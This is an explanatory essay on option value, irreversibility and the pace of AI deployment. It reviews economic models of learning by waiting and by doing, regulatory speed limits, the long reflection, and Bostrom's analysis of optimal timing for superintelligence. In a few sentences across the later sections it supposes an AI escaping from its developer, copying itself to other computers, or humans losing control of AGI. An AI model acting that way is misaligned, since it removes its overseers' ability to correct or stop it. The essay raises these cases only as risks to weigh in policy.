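Launching a system is a yes-or-no choice, but decisions about how much AI to use, or how much computing power to devote to developing it, are matters of degree. For those decisions, the prospect of better information can be a reason to do either more or less now.

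In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that tells the two cases apart. It concerns how much one extra unit of use today will cost people in the future, assuming that they respond as well as they can. This cost depends on what they will believe by then. Suppose people now think there is a 50% chance that a technology is harmful, and research will soon move this to either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. Here are two invented patterns of costs:

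| | Cost if people believe 10% | Cost if people believe 50% | Cost if people believe 90% | Average cost after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Pattern B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Without research, people would still put the probability of danger at 50%. Under pattern A, the prospect of research raises the expected cost of an extra unit from 3 to 5, so people should use less now. Under pattern B, it lowers the cost from 6 to 5, so they should use more. In pattern A, costs rise faster and faster as people become more convinced of the danger. Epstein proved that the prospect of research justifies less use now whenever costs rise this way.

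In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied this reasoning to a product that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and the damage depends on the total that has built up. Between the two periods, scientists may learn how toxic it is. Gollier and colleagues asked whether people who expect such research should consume less in the first period than people who expect none.

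Two effects pull in opposite directions. People who will know more later can adapt to the true danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their later consumption will also depend on what the research finds, which makes their future more variable, and cautious people prepare for a variable future by holding back. The second effect is larger only if:

prudence > 2 × risk aversion

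Risk aversion is how much people dislike a gamble compared with receiving its average result for certain. Prudence is how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more. For a utility function *v*, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. The standard utility function has constant relative risk aversion γ, so at consumption *c* the two measures equal γ/*c* and (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition then holds only if γ is below 1.

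Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. In Weitzman's example of a collapse in consumption, an extra dollar was worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption. That implies a γ of 2, which does not meet the condition.

Irreversibility is another reason for restraint. Gollier and colleagues simulated a case in which people cannot remove a toxic product faster than it decays naturally. The table compares what happens when people expect no research with what happens when they expect research that will move a 50% probability to 30% or 70%.

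| γ | Effect of research on use now, if people can remove the product | Effect if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | No change | Falls |
| 2 | Rises | Could rise or fall, depending on the quality of the research |

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that irreversibility justifies restraint more often than these results suggest, because Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and restraint can be right even where the condition fails. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Gollier and colleagues' condition identifies when every improvement in information would justify restraint, whereas Narain and colleagues ask about particular cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but that it fails when people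 are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, which in the standard utility function means a high γ. In a later book chapter, Gollier and Treich still conclude that the rule "more uncertainty, so more flexibility" has a weak economic basis.

The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a single irreversible launch than for limiting the use of AI in general. Expecting to know more soon does not by itself justify using less AI today, because people who know more can also correct their mistakes more easily. It becomes a much better reason if using AI today weakens their ability to correct them.

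### Irreversible precautions

Precautions can be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad, whom Gollier and colleagues quote, observed that if a country invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low, it cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. In his model, this irreversibility made early precautions a mistake.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) compares the two kinds of irreversibility in one example. A government can spend $2 billion to end a form of pollution. The damage now costs $20 per ton each year, and in ten years it will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ending the pollution now has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

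But if the government waits ten years, it can adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected spending and causes $1.243 billion in extra pollution damage, so it comes out ahead by $87 million. Small changes to the example can reverse this result:

| Assumption | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| Original example | $87 million |
| The pollution clears half as fast | −$162 million |
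| The damage will be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | $506 million |

Longer-lasting pollution makes the damage harder to reverse, which favors acting now. Greater uncertainty favors waiting, even though it makes the worst case worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be high, the government will want the policy whether or not it waited. Waiting helps if the damage turns out to be low, because the government then avoids wasting $2 billion.

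Applied to AI, this would mean that a more frightening worst case is no reason to hurry into expensive precautions if the average danger is the same. But in Pindyck's example, the government can still adopt the policy ten years later. If the bad news about AGI were that people had already lost control of it, it would be too late for any policy, and waiting would have no such advantage.

The value of waiting also depends on how much of a precaution's cost people can recover. With Pindyck's original numbers, the government should act at once if canceling the policy in ten years would recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. A legislature can repeal a rule requiring safety tests and lose little more than the money already spent on testing. A company that closes its research division may not be able to rebuild it, because the staff will have moved elsewhere.

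According to the economist Charles Sims, the irreversible costs of environmental policy often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. Those costs include political inflexibility, since governments may be unable to drop a policy that no longer makes sense. A pause in AI development that was meant to be temporary could become permanent in the same way.

Option value does not support a ban that nobody could lift. In the launch example, with perfect tests and a 5% chance of a hazard, waiting is worth 85 and never launching is worth 0, entirely because a developer who waits can still launch later. Even if the delay is temporary, the developer never recovers the 10 points of benefits lost by waiting.

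### Existential security and the long reflection

Some philosophers apply this reasoning to humanity's future as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes, Ord proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or other permanent disaster is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards try to bring that future about.

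A constant low risk would not be enough, because repeated gambles eventually lead to ruin. But if the risk started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering such a disaster would be about 90%. Ord thinks of the total risk as a budget that humanity has to divide among all future generations.

The Long Reflection is a proposed period of reflection that would come before any permanent choice, for the same reason that Arrow and Fisher's planner leaves the land wild. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, quoted in Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that such a period might be justified before an irreversible decision such as "whether to attempt spreading to the stars". The blog post *For A Deep Reflection*, which opens with Ord's description of the idea, calls this the most important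 decision humanity will ever make. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill, who developed the idea of the long reflection with Ord, offers a more general version. He thinks humanity should aim for "viatopia", a society on course for a very good future without having decided which one. More exactly, its expected value must be at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. MacAskill compares it to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before they know what they want to do. Such a society would have very little risk of catastrophe, be able to avoid wars, encourage people to think about their values, and leave many different futures possible. The long reflection is one form this could take, but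 it need not last long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

MacAskill's version allows people to build superintelligence first and reflect afterwards. Tristan Katz objected in the comments that if the transition to superintelligence is so dangerous, the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe. The option value of waiting supports his objection if the transition itself could be the irreversible step, for example by locking in one group's values.

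### Who would use the option

The value of a later decision depends on who will make it. According to a common argument for preventing human extinction, even people who doubt that the future will be good should want humanity to survive, because later generations will know more and can always stop if things go badly. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the people in a terrible future would probably be unable or unwilling to stop. If they were wise and cooperative enough to do so, their world would probably not have become so terrible.

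Suppose humanity will one day face a permanent choice, such as whether to settle other planets, and a bad choice would do 100 units of harm (an invented figure). Careful, altruistic people would refuse a bad plan, while indifferent or malicious decision-makers would go ahead with it.

| Who decides | Chance that they are in charge | Chance that their plan is bad | Expected loss if they could not refuse | Loss avoided by refusing |
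|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, altruistic people | 50% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Indifferent or malicious decision-makers | 50% | 60% | 30 | 0 |

The option to refuse avoids only 5 of the 35 points of expected loss, because the people who need it least are the most likely to use it.

Good intentions may not be enough either. The post quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's concern that if people settle space before they have finished reflecting, the distances between settlements could make it very hard for them to coordinate. Replying to MacAskill, Wei Dai argues that people disagree about which arguments are good, that most lack the ability or philosophical training to improve their values by reflection, and that AI may make this worse. If only a few people are in charge, they may keep their own options open while closing everyone else's. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that MacAskill's essay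 doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth.

Lukas Gloor, another critic quoted in the post, thinks the option still has some value. Even careful people would still face some risks after a long reflection. They might also discover something that changes which risks seem most important, for example that failing to act is more dangerous than acting. Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

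A more practical reply is to improve the odds that careful people will be in charge. If their chance in the example rose from 50% to 60%, the expected loss from bad decision-makers would fall from 30 to 24. That gain of 6 points is larger than the 5 the original option was worth. The post similarly recommends working on both survival and how good the future will be if humanity survives.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), rejects the whole plan. According to the EA Forum page, both Stocker and Hanson object that humanity could not reach existential security without first making the decisions it is supposed to postpone. Eliminating nearly all risk might require a world government or changes to human minds, and either might be irreversible. This is a serious problem for a reflection lasting thousands of years, because somebody would have to stop every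 group on Earth from building dangerous technology throughout that time, and whoever had the power to do that could also use it to end the reflection on their own terms.

These objections apply less to a pause of a few years in AI development. The people deciding what to do when it ended would mostly be people alive today, with similar values and institutions, and they would not have to eliminate every other risk first. They would still have to be willing to extend the pause if researchers found serious problems. If companies and governments had already decided to resume on a fixed date whatever researchers found, the pause would have no option value, just as a test has none if the developer ignores its results.

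## How fast to proceed when use also teaches

A developer can usually release an AI system to a thousand people, or to one industry, and expand later. How large the first release should be depends on how people learn what the technology does. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, such as when researchers study existing systems. Learning by doing happens only when people build or use more of the technology. For example, researchers can't find out in a laboratory what happens to schools once every student has an AI tutor.

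In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, for at least six months. *Technology Speed Limits* calls the proposed pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from building them. The point about learning is fair, since six months of studying GPT-4 would have revealed little about how people would use its successors. But the good outcome doesn't prove that going ahead was a sensible gamble.

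Four economic models work out how fast to go under different assumptions about learning.

### When time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, a school system that has built its teaching around AI may be unable to remove it after learning that it harms students.

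The key assumption is that people learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, however many sectors have switched. A planner who wants the best average result should switch a sector when:

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as the fear of a disaster fades. In a numerical example from the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and assume that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula then gives these results:

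| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using AI if it improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates, because halving the chance of a disaster roughly doubles the damage that a planner can risk. But in their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption can slow down over time if sectors differ in how much they benefit from the technology rather than in how much harm it could do.

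Surprisingly, the technology that improves faster takes longer to reach every sector, because damage is proportional to the technology's productivity and so keeps growing after the disaster. At the example's discount rate of 4% a year, damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026) = 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, but 1 / (0.04 − 0.038) = 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also makes the future benefits more valuable, but a planner who waits a few years loses only a small part of them.

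If damage is a fixed amount, the result reverses, and people should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that it is more natural to assume proportional damage for many of the feared harms from AI. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since a more capable system can break into more computers. It is less obvious for students who stop learning to write, because they might lose as much by relying on a mediocre chatbot as on an excellent one.

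The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so those who delay can always adopt a better version later. If developers need customers' money to improve their systems, delay slows that improvement and is less attractive than the model implies. Slow adoption also does not protect against an AI that escapes from the company building it.

The dates in the table depend heavily on how quickly people learn, so the case for a gradual start is much stronger than the case for any particular schedule. If a disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of twenty, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years for the slower technology and 13 for the faster one.

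### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that using AI can reveal whether it is harmful. In each of two periods, a planner decides how much of the economy should use AI, which brings a benefit but may also do damage that exceeds it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so only full use is certain to reveal the truth.

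Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each period, harmful AI does damage of 50, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 30%, first-period use loses 5 on average (10 − 0.3 × 50). But if people can stop using harmful AI, they have a 70% chance of gaining another 10 in the second period and otherwise lose nothing more. This adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 on average, so trying AI gains 1.3 overall, which is better than never using it.

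The best share of the economy to start with depends on whether people can reverse adoption:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | All | 73% |
| 22% | None | All | 44% |
| 30% | None | All | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to try AI. At 15%, AI looks worthwhile on average, but the planner keeps part of the economy out of it in case it proves unsafe. At 22%, AI no longer looks worthwhile on average, but the planner may still try it in part of the economy because the trial might show that it is safe enough to use everywhere.

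Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning". If it is the only kind available, nobody needs to adopt AI early to learn, and irreversibility can only be a reason for delay. Laboratories work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the lab. They work less well when people change their behavior in response to a product. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how a whole country argues.

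Policy can also make adoption easier to reverse. Gans recommends funding alternatives to the dominant AI design, so that people have something to switch to if that design proves harmful.

In this model, damage is proportional to use, and people survive the first period and can act on what they learned. Both assumptions may be false for an AI that escapes human control. The case for learning by doing is strongest for harms that appear gradually and that people can still correct. The weakening of people's skills and bargaining power appears gradually but may be hard to reverse, so the last column applies. It supports at most a partial trial unless the chance of harm is low.

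### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Gans's planner controls adoption directly, whereas a real regulator has to influence developers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer who is more optimistic about AI than the regulator and ignores most of the harm to other people. The developer can release a system to everyone immediately or first test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal harm but exposes more people to it. After the test, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it.

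Economists usually recommend taxing harmful activities by the amount of harm they do. One way is to charge the developer afterwards for the actual damage. But suppose a system would earn 100, and the developer expects damage of 20 while the regulator expects 150. The developer expects to make money even after paying the tax, so it releases the system. The tax is an even weaker deterrent if the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

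The other way is to charge in advance for the harm that the regulator expects. This can deter a release that the regulator considers harmful, but it does not lead the developer to run a test of the right size. Suppose a test on a share *x* of the population has a probability of √*x* of revealing the truth and does 50*x* of expected harm. The regulator thinks that knowing the truth is worth 40, so the value of the test is:

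40√*x* − 50*x*

This is highest when *x* is 16%. The developer thinks knowing the truth is worth 80, because it expects the test to go well and a profitable release to follow. Even if the tax makes it bear the full cost of 50*x*, the developer will test the system on 64% of the population. The regulator estimates that a test of that size is worth nothing, compared with 8 for a test on 16% of people.

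A higher tax could correct this, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is. Developers would understate their optimism, because the correction gives pessimists a lower tax. A single tax for all developers would be too low for some and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule does better. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a sandbox test of a set size (16% of the population in this example). After the test, the regulator either allows wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator needs only its own estimates. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each tests on as many people as the limit allows.

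This rule is optimal given the regulator's beliefs, so it doesn't protect against the regulator's own errors. It also assumes that a release can be withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues find that, in a special case where release is permanent, the regulator should simply allow or forbid it at the start. But if only wide release is permanent, a contained test beforehand could still prevent a mistake.

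They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such testing. The release is evidence that a developer will sometimes limit a release voluntarily, but not that it will choose the limit best for society.

### A limit on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a developer can raise the level of a technology in each period but can never lower it. The level could represent the technology's capability or how widely people use it. The developer gives society's losses less weight than society does, or gains disproportionately if things go well. The developer also knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what the developer will learn or how far the developer's interests differ from society's.

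Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology. The developer pays no tax below that level and may not exceed it. The regulator chooses the level it would pick if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. It might allow a large increase after reassuring tests and none after a worrying incident.

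They prove that no other rule offers society a better worst-case guarantee. In the worst case, the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee more than society would get if the regulator ran the technology itself.

The rest of the proof shows that a speed limit never does worse. Suppose each level of the technology gives society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 40 if it is dangerous, but the developer bears only half of the loss. Ignoring the value of waiting, society would want to stop if the chance of danger were above 20%, while the developer would want to stop only if it were above 33%.

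- If the developer privately learns that the chance is 40%, it stops below the limit, and society benefits from its caution.
- If the developer learns that the chance is 25%, it continues although society would want it to stop. But it can go no further than the regulator would have gone without that information.

A tax lacks this protection. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied an earlier model without learning by waiting and found that a tax on each unit of research could lead to unlimited losses. As long as no disaster happens, the developer becomes just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, even when society would want to stop. They call this "weak optimism". It is a particular danger with technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because people can easily mistake a long period without disaster for proof of safety.

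Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. Suppose the regulator sets the same limits and also promises the developer a reward for reaching them. If the developer receives bad news, the reward encourages it to keep going, so the regulator would do better to cancel the reward. A developer who foresees this has no reason to believe the promise. The adaptive speed limit avoids the problem because each new limit is the one the regulator would choose at that point. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other rule both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it.

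The guarantee covers the worst case only for what the developer knows and wants. It still depends on the regulator's estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, which experts on AGI cannot agree on. If that estimate is far too low, the limits will be far too high. The proof also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, but a real regulator might raise the limits under pressure from the industry.

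### How the four models compare

| Model | How people learn | Whether they can go back | Source of conflict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not in every sector | Firms ignore part of the damage | Start slowly and usually speed up as years pass without a disaster |
| Gans | Mainly by doing | Both cases | None; one planner decides | Adopt in order to learn if people can go back; otherwise a partial trial may be best |
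| Guerreiro and colleagues | By testing on some users | Yes, in the main version | Developers ignore harm to others and are more optimistic | Limit the test, then allow release or order withdrawal |
| *Technology Speed Limits* | Both ways | No | Developers feel losses less or gains more | Limit growth in each period and revise the limit |

The recommendations suit different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. A limited test makes sense for an AI tutor, since a school can stop using it if it proves faulty. For a system that might copy itself to other computers, limiting development makes more sense than limiting the number of customers.

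### Rivals, measurement and safety research

None of the four models includes rival countries, or companies racing each other to build the same technology. Gan (2026) models a race between companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists). Each company gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds by hurrying. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. A country that sets a speed limit alone may also lose companies to places with looser rules, which Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage.

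Rivalry can also favor delay. As Gans notes, countries can learn from each other's use of AI. Each then has a reason to let others go first and find the problems, so people may learn too slowly.

A speed limit also requires the regulator to measure the technology's level. METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, but according to Anthropic this was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A regulator could not enforce a limit of 100 hours with a test that can't measure much beyond 16. It could instead limit computing power, which is easier to observe, but better methods can make AI more capable without more computing power.

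Finally, the models are mainly about finding out whether a technology is dangerous, but time can also help people make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly extend their model to cover this, and find that an adaptive speed limit is still best. But as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan also distinguishes the danger of each month spent with a powerful system from the danger of each step to a more powerful one. Going slowly means spending more months with powerful systems while still taking the same number of steps.

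Suppose each month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, each step adds 0.5, and a developer plans ten steps. At one step a month, the total risk is about 6%. At one step every three months, it is about 8%, so the slower pace is more dangerous if people do nothing with the extra time. If safety research during those months halves the risk from every month and every step, the total falls to about 4%.

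## What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that AGI might cure, so delaying AGI for safety research could mean more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay would still be justified. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

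Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Most of the disagreement about his results comes from that choice.

### The 97% limit

People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

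(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching then increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁ / (*q*₁*m*₀)

| Life expectancy after launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
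|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The limit depends mostly on how much life AGI would add. If it cured many diseases but did not stop aging, and people gained only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third.

The limit also depends on how many people would benefit. In the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked why everyone should expect a longer life when rich people or rich countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If only 10% of people got the 1,400 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. If only 1% did, the limit would be 25%.

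### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers reduce the danger. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). For a yearly reduction of 10%, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining life is:

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

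The first part is the years they live before the launch. The second is their chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, people should launch at once. Bostrom's results include the following delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
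|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

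The longest delays in most columns come with fairly slow safety progress. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If a 50% risk falls by 1% of its value each year, a year of research lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so those deaths lower the survival rate by about 1.25 points. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes nearly all the danger, and people have no reason to wait longer.

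Launching the AI can be very dangerous even at the best time. If the chance that it kills everyone starts at 50% and safety progress cuts that chance by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance is still 19%.

These delays are probably too short even for someone who accepts Bostrom's values. To get an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about 8.2 billion is only about 0.75% a year, because most people die when they are old. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the delay at 20% risk and 10% progress from 8 months to about 11 years. The true delay is somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but still many times longer than Bostrom's.

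The best delay also differs from person to person. At a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 8 years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that people who are sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives them priority should favor an earlier date. He also considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, AGI offers less and the young have more to lose, so the best date is much later. Bostrom rejects it because people may lose interest in a longer life only when they expect to spend it in poor health.

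### Discounting and attitudes to risk

Some people care less about benefits the further away they are. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3% a year, which makes 1,400 years of life worth about 33 discounted years and the ordinary 40 years worth about 18. The limit on acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching.

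A higher discount rate can favor either more or less delay, depending on how good life would be afterwards. These are Bostrom's delays for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year:

| Discount rate | Life after launch as good as now | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If AGI only lengthens life, impatient people care less about the distant extra years and more about not dying soon. But if it also makes life much better, they want the improvement quickly.

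Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year slightly less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the delay in the same case rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. At a starting risk of 20%, it rises from zero to 1.1 years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

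Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

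In Bostrom's calculation, if AGI would carry a 50% risk today, the best pause after it arrives lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the period of fastest progress. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then take the same 1.3-year pause.

Pausing before release is much easier to defend than rushing to develop AGI. In this scenario, the risk at launch is about 20% if AGI arrives on schedule and 26% if developers rush. Under Bostrom's method, the extra six percentage points are acceptable because people would otherwise die during the five years of waiting. Someone who put more weight on humanity's survival could reject the rush and still support the pause.

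The case for the pause depends on two further assumptions. One is that research would speed up once AGI existed, which nobody can yet measure. The other is that AGI is harmless until release. If it could escape from the company that built it, as earlier sections discussed, the period before release would be dangerous too.

Bostrom also considers the case where researchers can test the system during the pause. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk of disaster, so one with an 80% risk usually fails and one with a 10% risk usually passes. In the five-year scenario, if people have no idea how dangerous AGI is when it arrives, the best fixed pause is 1.3 years and leaves an average risk of 20.2%. With tests, they wait 3.2 years on average and the risk falls to 17.3%. In another scenario, tests let people launch two years sooner but with a slightly higher risk. In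 both scenarios, people do better by acting on test results than by choosing a launch date in advance.

With better medicine, fewer people would die while waiting for AGI. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, before anyone released it, the best pause in the five-year scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits it would change the result. Bostrom replied that medical progress against aging has been slow, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This is one of the better arguments for delay within Bostrom's framework, because a narrower AI that helped cure diseases would save lives and make it less urgent to risk releasing AGI.

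### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the policy reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future people's interests matter. He also thinks Bostrom uses an estimate of people's well-being in place of what they want. Häggström believes most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

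Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive now care about more than their own years of life. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it could be one part of a better view and is worth studying separately. He argued that concern for children and grandchildren, which favors waiting, roughly cancels out concern for aging parents, which favors hurrying. On who should decide, he said that a patient may have the final say about an operation and still want someone to analyze the risks. He also wrote in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

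The reply about parents is reasonable about living relatives, but it does not address people's wish for humanity to continue after them. It is hard to say how strong that wish is. Critics in the discussion pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. A commenter on Bostrom's side cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not see human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

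Even a modest concern for future generations makes the delays much longer. Another commenter recalculated Bostrom's delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and they could still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120. The recalculated delay was at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

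### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom's simple model adds up individual life expectancies. In a footnote, he says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader noticed that the model would then favor killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3% to 1,400 years, a trade almost everyone would think monstrous. The average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, compared with 40 years if no one were killed.

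The critic added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than the deal, because the deal would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy increases, not that the risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the results are the same. Finally, a lottery that kills 97% of people leaves the survivors far better off than the dead, and some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance.

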